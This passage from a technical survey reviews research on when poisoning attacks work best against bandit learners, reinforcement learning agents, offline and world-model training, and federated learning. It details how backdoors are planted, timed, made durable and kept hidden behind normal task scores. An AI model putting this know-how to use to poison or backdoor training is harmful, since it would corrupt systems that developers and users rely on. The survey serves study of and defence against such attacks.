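where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_i$ is how often the learner has picked it, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The second term is a bonus for arms the learner knows little about. It grows slowly while the learner neglects an arm, so the learner eventually comes back. In Jun and colleagues' simulations, the attacker made a large change near the beginning, after which the total cost grew slowly. The early change lowered the other arm's average so far that its bonus took a very long time to make up the difference.

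Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, and proved that no attack can do much better. Against ε-greedy with exploration falling as $1/t$, the total must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. An attacker of UCB who knows how long the run will last can make all the changes in the opening rounds, while the learner is trying each arm for the first time. This requires very large changes to individual rewards, which would be impossible in a system that accepts only clicks or ratings from one to five.

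Zuo's lower bound also shows why an attacker who starts late must make a larger total change. To displace an arm that the learner has already picked $N$ times, the attacker must make changes that add up to at least about $N$ times the gap between the two arms, and $N$ grows during the clean rounds before the attack.

These results apply to learners that weight all past rewards equally. A learner with a constant learning rate gives older rewards less and less weight. At a rate of 0.1, seven false zeros in a row lower A's estimate from 1 to 0.48, whether they come in round 100 or round 1,000,000. The attack takes few false rewards at any time, but it is easy to undo, since a single genuine reward raises the estimate to 0.53.

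### Bootstrapped value estimates

In a problem with many states, the agent also has to judge an action by where it leads. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each transition to a next state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

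Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. The agent learns partly from its own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping spreads the effect of a false reward to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting change of 1 in the value of one state changes the value of a state ten steps earlier by about 0.35. The correction has to spread the same way, and it can start only when the agent revisits the transition with the false reward. If the false values keep the agent away from that transition, the error can last, as it did in the greedy bandit.

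This has a limit in Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved that if the attacker changes each reward by at most $\Delta$, the estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of their true values. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, that bound is ten times the largest change to any single reward.

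Agents that use a neural network instead of a table lack this protection. Changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and errors can compound until the values become enormous. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that such values could fail to return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of further steps. In another failed run, the agent reached its goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from these successes because its value estimates had collapsed.

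### Replay memory

Many agents store their transitions in a replay memory and train on random samples from it, so they can train on a single poisoned transition many times. How often they do so depends on when it arrived.

Suppose the memory keeps everything and the agent draws $b$ transitions at random after each step. By step $T$, it will have trained on a transition from step $t$ about

$$b\sum_{n=t}^{T}\frac{1}{n} \approx b\,\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

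times. In a run of a million steps, this is about $6.9b$ for a transition from step 1,000 and $0.7b$ for one from step 500,000. The earlier one gets ten times as much training.

If the memory holds only the most recent transitions, the agent draws each one about $b$ times before discarding it. Once the memory is full, the agent no longer draws earlier poison more often than later poison, unless the later poison arrives too close to the end of training to be drawn about $b$ times. But discarding a poisoned transition does not undo what the agent has already learned from it or replace the data that the agent collected under its influence. Two of the three algorithms that Nikishin and colleagues tested kept all their transitions, and the third kept the latest 100,000.

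### The primacy bias

Nikishin and colleagues define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. They tested whether a bad start can do lasting harm even when plenty of good data follows, though their experiments involved no attacker.

In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. The agent collected 100 transitions and trained on them 100,000 times before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. An otherwise identical agent without this start learned the task.

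In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step, where one is standard, performed poorly on the same task. To test whether its data was the cause, the team gave its stored transitions to a fresh agent with the same settings, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. So the first agent had gathered good enough data but could not learn from it. This failure differs from the bandit's, where the learner never saw the evidence it needed. An early attack could in principle cause either failure, but more exploration would help only with the bandit's.

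The team then tried resetting all or part of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay memory. This raised the scores of three algorithms, averaged over the middle half of the results, by 26% to 34%. For one of them, resets more than doubled performance when the agent made 32 updates per step. Agents that train more on each piece of data seem to suffer more from a bad start and gain more from resets.

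Resets would be a risky defence against poison. A reset removes what the network has learned, but the poisoned transitions stay in the memory and the new network trains on them again. Emptying the memory as well would remove them, but Nikishin and colleagues found that regularly emptying it hurt performance badly. A defender would have to find the poisoned transitions and delete only those.

### Is early overfitting really the cause?

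Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment on a different task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 transitions and trained on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times. Agents that trained more on this early data took longer to start learning, but they could still learn.

Hussing and colleagues attribute the failure to exploding value estimates. The estimates were far too high even on data the agent had already seen, where overfitting should have produced correct values. The errors likely began because the agent overestimated actions it had never tried, and grew because of the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. When the team rescaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, the estimates stayed reasonable and the agent began to learn straight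 after the 100,000 updates.

With 32 updates per step, value estimates also exploded in ordinary training, at arbitrary points in the run. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the danger depends on how much of the environment the agent has explored, rather than on how long it has trained. If so, an attacker might be able to do lasting damage in the middle of a run, for instance when the agent enters a part of the environment it hardly knows. But exploding values cannot be the whole explanation, because resets still helped after the team had stopped the values from exploding.

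Researchers now mostly study the broader problem of plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing an experienced network with a fresh one. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are their parameters, both networks train on the same current task in the same way, and plasticity loss is the difference in their final losses:

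$$L(\text{train}(\theta_{\text{old}})) - L(\text{train}(\theta_{\text{new}})).$$

Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment made much the same comparison, but measured the agent's score instead of the loss. In their survey, Klein and colleagues describe how researchers have moved from blaming early overfitting to studying causes they can measure inside the network, such as neurons that hardly respond to any input, growing weights, and features that no longer distinguish between different states. They think the most likely root of the problem is that data and targets keep changing in reinforcement learning. Frequent updates probably make the problem worse without being the main cause, since agents that update at ordinary rates also lose plasticity.

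Plasticity loss can also protect an agent from poison that arrives late, because a network that has become worse at learning anything new should learn less from the poison too. But poison from before the decline becomes harder to remove. The same may be true of image classifiers, because they have critical learning periods.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the term "primacy bias" to language models, using it for a model's reliance on what it learned in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. They first trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the digit frequencies were in the first stage, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits. In language models, they found that reinforcement learning on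 tasks with checkable answers left the internal features from pretraining almost unchanged. Here the early experience is a whole training stage, so the cause could be quite different from the cause in the robot experiments.

### Attackers who react to the agent

Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker who want a Q-learning agent to follow a target policy. A non-adaptive attacker changes the reward for a given transition in the same way throughout the run. An adaptive attacker also sees the agent's current value estimates and uses them to choose each change. The comparison is based on the number of rounds in which the estimates do not yet favour the target policy, not on how many rewards the attacker changes or by how much.

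One test used a chain of five states, where the agent can move left or right and earns a reward for reaching the right end. The attacker wanted it to keep walking into the wall at the left end. In runs of 100,000 rounds, a non-adaptive attacker who could change each reward by up to 0.2 needed about 9,430 rounds. An adaptive attacker with a limit of 1 needed only about 30, and an improved version needed 13. The larger limit explains little of the difference, because non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly with a higher limit. But at a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

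An adaptive attacker has an advantage because it can use false rewards to lead the agent to the states that matter. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the agent happens to explore them. For example, if the agent prefers to go right and explores in 10% of rounds, it moves left only 5% of the time. The chance of three left moves in a row is then 1 in 8,000, and the chance of six in a row is 1 in 64 million.

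Zhang and colleagues proved that the time their adaptive attack needs in simple grid worlds grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided the attacker can make large changes and cares about the agent's behaviour in only a few states. For non-adaptive attacks they proved an exponential upper bound, which does not rule out a faster non-adaptive attack. But in simulations with chains of 3 to 12 states, the time needed by the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

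In these simulations, most of the tampering happened at the start of the run. The agent adopted the target policy early and then mostly kept to it. The attack stayed active throughout, so the simulations don't show that the attacker could have stopped early. The agents explored in 10% of rounds and had a constant learning rate of 0.9, so each update replaced 90% of the old estimate. Without further false rewards, such an agent should soon unlearn the target policy wherever it still explores. Experiments on game-playing agents have tested this kind of recovery directly.

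### When reward poisoning fails or stays expensive

The bound on value estimates also implies that sufficiently small changes to the rewards cannot work in the long run. If every estimate is within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value, the comparison between two actions can be wrong by at most twice that amount. The agent therefore ends up with the right policy if

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\left[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)\right],$$

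where $Q^*$ gives the true values and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The bracket is the best action's lead over the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that this lead is large. In the five-state chain, the threshold was 0.0069. They could guarantee a successful attack only above 0.132, but attacks with a limit of 0.1 worked in practice, so the true boundary lies somewhere lower.

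The guarantee holds for any attack schedule if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Under the same conditions, the effects of even large changes eventually wear off if the attacker stops, because Q-learning reaches the right values from any starting point. But an agent that relies on random exploration may take exponentially longer to recover as the number of states grows, so the damage could outlast a real training run.

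*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's total change to the rewards instead of the change to each reward. The paper studies linear environments, in which each action in each state has a list of features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. It calls an environment attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in almost every episode while the average change to the rewards per episode shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

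An environment can be attacked with little poisoning if some false reward function leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged but makes every alternative worse by a positive margin $\epsilon$. The attacker then alters rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, which happens less and less often. If the largest possible margin is zero or negative, the total amount of poisoning has to grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learning algorithm with no defences. No choice of timing avoids this, so heavy poisoning at the start cannot replace continued poisoning.

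Suppose the learner in the earlier bandit example knows that both arms depend on one unknown number $\theta$, with A paying $\theta$ and B paying $\theta/2$. The true value is 1, so the rewards are the same as before. The attacker again falsifies A's first reward to 0, while B pays 0.5. Fitting $\theta$ to both rewards by least squares gives 0.2, so the learner expects 0.2 from A and 0.1 from B, and returns to A. Every genuine reward from B is now evidence that A is better. To keep the learner on B, the attacker would have to keep falsifying B's rewards too, round after round.

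An attacker who can set the reward for every state and action separately does not have this problem, which is why Rakhsha and colleagues could prove that reward changes can always install a target policy. When states and actions share features, the attacker can no longer set each reward separately. This protection depends on the target policy, so an environment that resists one target may be easy to attack with another.

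Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their predictions on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. Because these tasks are not linear, the team first trained a model to find features that made them approximately linear. This training varies from run to run, so the test could class one version of a task as attackable and another as resistant. Between 97% and 100% of attacks succeeded on versions classed as attackable, while between 88% and 93% failed on versions classed as resistant. The mathematical guarantee covers only the linear versions, so a developer could not rely on it to show that the original task is safe.

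## What have experiments on reinforcement learning agents found?

Most experiments on poisoning reinforcement learning agents test only one starting point for the attack. In some early experiments, the attack began after the agent had learned its task. Researchers later planted backdoors in agents that were still learning, and two studies from 2025 compared different starting points.

### Attacks that begin after the agent has learned its task

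In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked deep Q-network (DQN) agents that played the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DQNs combine Q-learning with a neural network and a replay memory. The attacker made small changes to the images the agents saw, calculated to make them choose a wrong action, but left the rewards alone. Once the agents' scores had almost stopped improving, the attacker began altering each image with a fixed probability.

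Scores fell steadily and then recovered at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, but they did not recover during the experiment at 0.8 and 1. The attack continued throughout, so the agents that recovered had learned to play well despite the altered images. They also played almost as well as the original agents when the images were normal. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the replay memory holds enough altered images for the agent to learn from them. Agents that explored with ε-greedy lost less of their score than agents that explored through random noise in their network's weights, but they started to recover later.

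*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) found the same pattern in CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. These attacks also began after the agent had learned the task. The agent recovered quickly when the attack probability was 0.2 or 0.4, but did not recover during the experiment when it was 0.8 or 1.

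They also derived a threshold for recovery. In their analysis, the share of unaltered experiences that the agent draws from its memory has to exceed the probability $p$ of an attack. Once the memory reflects the attack, this means

$$1 - p > p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.5.$$

The results are consistent with this threshold, but also with any other between 0.4 and 0.8, since the team tested no values in between. The derivation assumes that the agent samples its memory uniformly, but the settings listed for the CartPole agents include prioritised replay, which draws some experiences more often than others.

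At the two higher probabilities, scores peaked shortly after the attack began because the memory still held unaltered experiences. After about 50,000 steps, new experiences had replaced all of these, and the benefit disappeared. Anyone who tested the agent before then would have underestimated the harm.

Both studies varied how much the attacker tampered, but neither tested an attack that started earlier in training. They therefore don't show whether a trained agent resists this kind of attack better than an untrained one.

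*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes an attack on an agent's rewards. At each training step, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in up to 5% of the experiences, choosing those with the greatest effect on the agent's loss. The agent learned more slowly but still eventually found the best actions.

### Backdoors planted from the start or after a delay

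An attacker planting a backdoor also needs the agent to learn its ordinary task, or nobody will deploy it. *TrojDRL* (2019), an early backdoor attack, poisoned a small percentage of the agent's training states at regular intervals, a schedule that was an assumption of the attack.

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker benefits from waiting before poisoning the training. In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. Poisoning from the first step quickly raised the attack success rate (ASR), but ordinary performance stayed near zero for the whole run. A developer would immediately notice that such an agent had failed, even without knowing why.

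The team then delayed the attack by 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the training run in four tasks: two pendulums, a two-legged walker and Hopper. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains on recent data and then discards it. Ordinary performance stayed low in all four tasks without a delay, but improved as the delay grew. In most tasks, both ordinary performance and attack success rate (ASR) approached their best values once the delay exceeded 40% to 50% of the run.

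An attacker who started the attack once the agent's scores levelled off did about as well as one who used the best fixed delay. In the study's main comparison, this version of the attack reached an attack success rate of 98% on Hopper, while the agent's ordinary performance was 94% of the best observed.

The feedback loop between policy and data could explain why early poisoning was so harmful. An untrained agent earns little reward from its real task, while the attacker offers a large reward for a single action. If the agent learns to seek that reward and keeps falling over, it collects hardly any data about hopping.

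But the sweep did not isolate the effect of timing, because an earlier start also allows more poison. An attacker who poisons every 32nd step of a million-step run poisons 31,250 steps when starting immediately and 15,625 when starting halfway. Li and colleagues' attack also changes its frequency during training, poisoning more often when the ASR is very low and less often when the ASR is acceptable but ordinary performance is poor.

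Waiting also helps the attacker calibrate the attack. Li and colleagues fit the trigger to the agent's policy after it has stabilised, and they suggest basing the false reward on the highest reward seen during the delay. An attacker who starts at the first step has only an untrained policy and has seen no rewards. Some of the damage in the early runs could therefore come from a larger amount of poison or poor calibration. Because the poisoning continued, the low scores on Hopper don't show that the agent would have kept performing badly if the attacker had stopped.

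Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, also built a delay into their backdoor attack. They argued that it is easier to learn one fixed response to a trigger than to learn the real task, so an early backdoor could take over training. To see how much the delay mattered, they removed it:

| Tasks | Ordinary performance with delay | Ordinary performance without delay | ASR with delay | ASR without delay |
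|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six control tasks (Gym) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Two multi-agent games (MPE) | 94.4% | 100% | 53.3% | 17.4% |
| Three simulated robots (PyBullet) | 89.7% | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |

The delay made no difference in the control tasks and was slightly counterproductive with the robots. In the multi-agent games it tripled the attack success rate, but not because it kept an early backdoor from taking over training, as Ma and colleagues suggested. If that were the reason, ordinary performance would have been worse without the delay, but it was better.

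One of the three robots was Hopper. If its ordinary performance had stayed near zero, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment, the three robots' average could not have exceeded 67%. The two attacks probably affect ordinary performance differently because Ma and colleagues adjust the size of the false rewards during training, reducing them when ordinary performance falls behind. In their tests, larger false rewards made the backdoor stronger and ordinary performance worse. An attacker who keeps the rewards small enough can apparently start early without ruining the agent, so a developer can't rely on bad scores to detect an early backdoor.

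Ma and colleagues' delay was also short, ending after ten episodes or, in tasks where learning starts slowly, once the agent had gained 5% of the possible improvement. Where ten episodes are a tiny part of the run, both versions received almost the same amount of poison, which makes the comparison fairer than Li and colleagues' sweep. But we can learn little from it about what would happen if the attacker waited until halfway through training.

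### Planting a backdoor in a trained agent

Li and colleagues' sweep ended at 50% of the run. Ma and colleagues tested a much later start by taking fully trained agents and poisoning their further training. This table compares the ASR in those agents with the ASR in agents poisoned while learning the same six control tasks from scratch:

| Task | One backdoor, new agent | One backdoor, trained agent | Several backdoors, new agent | Several backdoors, trained agent |
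|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Acrobot | 88.5% | 75.6% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 91.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 42.6% |
| MountainCar | 72.6% | 80.8% | 71.4% | 74.9% |
| Pendulum | 82.1% | 86.6% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | 89.1% | 33.3% | 79.0% | 33.3% |
| Average | 87.0% | 74.5% | 84.0% | 68.8% |

On average, the ASR was about 12 points lower in trained agents with one backdoor and 15 points lower in those with several. Ma and colleagues report a drop of 10.5 points for one backdoor and a slight rise for several, but the average they compare against also includes the multi-agent games and the robots. Their conclusion that a late start hardly matters with several backdoors does not hold on the six tasks alone.

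The averages also combine opposite effects. Whether there was one backdoor or several, trained agents were easier to attack in CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, and harder to attack in the other three tasks. Bipedal Walker accounts for about three quarters of the average drop with one backdoor. Its ASR of 33.3% seems to come from a third of the attempts succeeding completely while the others failed. Ma and colleagues calculate a combined score for each attempt, the harmonic mean of ordinary performance and ASR. That score averaged 33.3%, but it would have averaged 50% if every attempt had reached an ASR of 33.3%.

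Ma and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rate to plasticity loss, but they inferred this from the attack results and did not measure plasticity. The explanation would also have to account for the three tasks that became easier to attack.

The amount of poison could differ here too, because Ma and colleagues define the budget by the interval between poisoned transitions, not by their total number. Any difference probably matters less than in Li and colleagues' sweep. When Ma and colleagues increased the interval from 16 to 64, which cuts the amount of poison to a quarter, the attack on the control tasks worked almost as well.

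The trained agents averaged 98.7% of ordinary performance with one backdoor, slightly better than the 97.0% for agents that learned from scratch. An attacker who waits until training ends may therefore get a backdoor that is a little better hidden but less likely to work.

The experiment on trained agents resembles reinforcement learning on pretrained language models more closely than the experiments that begin with random parameters do. The resemblance is still distant, because the networks that control a pendulum or a lunar lander are tiny and are trained on only a single task.

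### Choosing valuable steps instead of a stage

Much of the research on when to poison is about finding individual steps where a change has the most effect. According to Li and colleagues, an attack called BadRL needs to poison fewer steps because it places triggers only in selected states. *COPA* (2022), a paper on defending offline agents, describes vulnerability-aware poisoning, which attacks agents as they learn online and uses a measure of the learner's vulnerability to decide when to poison.

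*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to recorded data. The attacker can change the dataset only by a fixed total amount, and makes most of the changes to transitions with a large temporal-difference error. This error is the gap between the agent's estimate of an action's value and the estimate implied by the reward and the next state. The paper shows that the model is more sensitive to changes to these transitions.

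The best steps to poison could fall anywhere in a run, so these methods don't establish whether poison does more damage early or late. An online attacker who picks vulnerable updates may poison mostly at the start, but only because the agent happens to be vulnerable then.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn a game by playing against an opponent downloaded from someone else. The opponent cannot tamper with the agent's rewards, observations or parameters. It makes only legal moves, some of which serve as the trigger. When the agent responds to the trigger with the action the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the agent earns more reward and learns to repeat the response.

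In the standard version, the opponent started the trigger at random moments throughout training, with a probability of 3%. The team also trained a separate network to choose the moments. It earned reward when the agent responded as intended and paid a penalty for each trigger. During training, the chosen triggers generally succeeded more than 80% of the time. In tests with random triggers in Pong, the results were much worse than with random timing:

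| Learning algorithm and network | ASR after random timing | ASR after learned timing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, convolutional | 34.4% | 18.3% |
| PPO, recurrent | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| DQN, convolutional | 31.4% | 12.4% |
| DQN, recurrent | 39.0% | 17.6% |

The network had learned to find moments when the agent could perform the desired action without losing reward. The agent responded at those moments but learned little about responding at other times. Random timing exposes the agent to the trigger in a wide variety of situations, including those where responding would reduce its reward. The penalty may also have led the network to use fewer triggers, so the gap does not measure the effect of timing alone. Still, the experiment shows that success during training can be a poor predictor of how well a backdoor works afterwards.

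An attacker can also learn how to distribute its effort over a training run. Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, trained an attacker that changes how a three-dimensional grid world responds to the agent's actions. The attacker is trained to make the agent adopt a behaviour that would not be optimal in the normal environment, while altering that environment as little as possible.

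In experiments by Bector and colleagues, the attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its discount factor, which determines how far ahead it plans, would usually be fixed, but here it changes with the effort the attacker is currently making. In some versions it also depends on how closely the agent under attack already follows the target behaviour. An older method with a fixed factor was still stuck on a poor strategy after about 20,000 training episodes. The best adaptive version found strategies that achieved high accuracy with little effort and in less time. The experiments compared ways of planning an attack and did not test whether an attack that begins later would do better.

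### How long the effects last

Some attacks become less effective during training. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker altered rewards to make agents copy a target behaviour in two simulated control tasks. Under the most effective attack, the agents' actions quickly moved close to the target and stayed there for a long time, drifting away only slowly towards the end, if at all. Under two other attacks, the agents drifted away much sooner and faster, and sometimes ended up further from the target than unattacked agents. Measuring these two attacks only early in training would have made them look far more successful than they were.

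Liu and colleagues tested what happens after poisoning stops by training a backdoored agent further against normal opponents in the game Surround. The attack success rate fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 steps and to 69.5% after 128,000. By then the agent averaged 9.4 points without the trigger, but only 3.1 against an opponent that spent 30% of its time steps on trigger moves.

This slow decline resembles the one in the Pythia experiment, probably because clean training again does little to counteract the backdoor. In Breakout, Pong and CartPole, the altered images directly lowered the agents' scores, so they had a strong incentive to adapt.

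Larger updates can make a reinforcement learning agent forget a backdoor faster, but they may also damage its performance. Ma and colleagues tried a form of fine-tuning that repeatedly changes the learning rate, a method that works well against backdoors in other deep learning systems. It removed the backdoor faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but the agent's performance on its real task collapsed and did not recover.

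### Damage that appears in a later stage

In offline reinforcement learning, a poisoned transition has no fixed position in the training run, because the training program usually draws transitions from the dataset in random order and uses many of them repeatedly. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes BAFFLE as the first attack to plant a backdoor through an offline dataset. BAFFLE adds a trigger to some of the recorded states, replaces the actions there with those of a weak agent, and raises the rewards so that these actions look good. The attacker finishes before training begins, so the important question is at which later stage the damage appears.

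Many developers train an agent offline first and then fine-tune it online. Poison in the offline data can stay harmless until the second stage. The agent's value estimates for actions missing from that data are little more than guesses. Wrong guesses do no harm while the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour, but once it starts to explore, it may try actions that it badly overrates. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites an attack that exploits this weakness by altering the offline rewards to increase the mismatch between the recorded data and what the agent encounters online.

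*UBA-ORL* describes a backdoor that becomes active through unlearning, a procedure that removes the influence of selected training data from a trained system. Developers may use unlearning to delete private information or remove suspected poison. A test run before unlearning would miss this backdoor, so the developer has to test the agent again afterwards.

Attackers can also poison training data after a clean first stage. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked agents that plan with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The developer trains this model on a large general dataset and later fine-tunes it on data from a particular robot or simulator. The attacker cannot access the general dataset, but alters the recorded next state in a limited fraction of the fine-tuning transitions.

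The altered model makes harmful plans look good, and small errors add up because the agent predicts many steps ahead. In several simulated control tasks, the attack greatly reduced the agents' performance, even though the altered transitions stayed close to the originals and passed the filters the team tested. Hu, Sun and Zheng chose the fine-tuning stage because an attacker is more likely to have access to local data than to the original training set. For such an attacker, the best time to act is when the developer accepts outside data.

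## What have experiments on classifiers and federated learning found?

In federated learning, the server that averages the participants' updates usually selects only some participants in each round, so an attacker may be able to poison some rounds but not others. Timing is easier to study here than in reinforcement learning, because honest participants' data does not change in response to the poison. In most of the experiments on backdoors, the attacker did better by waiting, but some experiments on general damage found that attacking immediately worked better.

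### How long a backdoor lasts after a single poisoned round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. They treated each of about 83,000 users as a participant and selected 100 per round. The attacker took part in only one round, but enlarged its update so much that it survived the averaging. Immediately afterwards, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and the team could then measure how quickly it faded.

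For one backdoor, they repeated this at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. The model quickly forgot the backdoor if it came in the very early rounds, but tended to keep it for a long time if it came after round 1,000. The paper describes this point as "90% of training time". Round 1,000 is only 10% of the way through the run, so the phrase may refer to the 90% of training still to come. That would mean the model was vulnerable for most of the run, not just the last tenth.

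The explanation offered by Bagdasaryan and colleagues depends on how the server combines updates. If $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s version after local training, the next shared model is

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of selected participants, $n$ the total number and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. Early in training, everyone's data teaches the model the same things, such as common words. The updates point in similar directions, add up to a large change and overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel out. If the remaining differences between 100 participants are independent, averaging shrinks them to about a tenth of their typical size.

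Backdoors also faded faster when their triggers were common sentences, probably because honest participants' data contained similar sentences. About 94% of the model's parameters represented individual words, and each participant changed only the parameters for words in its own data. The parameters for a rare trigger's words could therefore remain almost unchanged for many rounds.

*BaFFLe* (2020), which proposes a defence for federated learning (unrelated to the offline reinforcement learning attack of the same name), found even faster forgetting in an image classifier. The attacker planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300 of training on CIFAR-10, and the backdoors' success rate dropped sharply within one round. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the model was still too immature to retain them.

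Once a model has matured, the exact round in which poisoning starts seems to matter much less. In *SPA* (2025), an attacker poisoned ten consecutive rounds, starting at either round 2,000 or round 2,090, and the backdoor was effective and persistent in both cases. The equal length makes the comparison fair, but both attacks came late, so it does not test early poisoning.

How long a backdoor appears to persist depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counted the rounds after an attack in which the backdoor still worked on a given share of triggered inputs. It worked on at least half of these inputs in only 1 to 10 rounds, but on at least a quarter in 272 to 387. Continuous attacks stayed above the 50% threshold for 4 to 10 rounds and sparse attacks for 1 to 3, but the two differed little at 25%. Clean training would produce this fast drop and long tail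 if it strongly corrected part of the backdoor and hardly affected the rest.

An attacker can also design a backdoor so that clean training weakens it less. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that backdoors last longer when the attack makes them more distinct from the ordinary task. Results from older, simpler backdoors may therefore overstate how quickly clean training removes a backdoor.

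### Flipped labels before and after round 75

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied an attack without a trigger. Malicious participants changed the labels on all their images of one class, for example from "dog" to "cat". Five of the 50 participants were malicious, and the server picked five participants at random in each of 200 rounds. The team measured recall, the share of that class's test images that the finished model still labelled correctly.

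When the malicious participants were available only before round 75, recall fell but recovered quickly once they left. A few runs on CIFAR-10 took 50 to 100 extra rounds to converge, but they also matched unpoisoned models in the end. When the malicious participants were available only from round 75 on, the final model could be considerably worse than an unpoisoned one.

Recall returned to normal almost as soon as the server picked fewer malicious participants, so the results don't show that late poison lasted longer. The damage depended mainly on who took part in the last few rounds. If the final round included at least one malicious participant, recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, than if it included none. For coats mislabelled as shirts, recall was 51.5% with at least one malicious participant in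 the final round and 89.6% with none.

If five of 50 participants are malicious, a random draw of five includes at least one of them only about 42% of the time, so most runs would end with a clean round that repaired much of the damage. A developer could also run several rounds with trusted participants before releasing the model. This should work well against flipped labels, because honest participants' data directly contradicts them, but much less well against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

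Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, describe a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, again with 200 rounds. They compare poisoning one class in the first 120 rounds with poisoning it in the last 60. Clean training after round 120 repaired the early damage, while late poisoning left the final model with worse results on that class. The early attack lasted twice as many rounds, so the late attack's greater effect can't be explained by more poisoning. But the model had 80 clean rounds to recover from the early attack and none after the late one, so the comparison again doesn't separate the model's vulnerability from its recovery time.

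The two studies are not independent. Wei and colleagues cite Tolpegin and colleagues for the main finding and take their graphs from Wei's 2022 doctoral thesis at the same university. They attribute the pattern to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they have learned when they train on something else.

The damage could also last for 30 to 50 rounds, far longer than in the earlier study, possibly because the attack was stronger. Only 10% of participants were malicious, but they made themselves available so often that each update had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. A defender who knew only the 10% figure would greatly underestimate the amount of poison.

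### Starting too late

Wei and colleagues report that poisoning usually takes several rounds to work, because the server averages the malicious updates with honest ones. An attack that starts too close to the end of training can therefore fail, as can one that stops too early.

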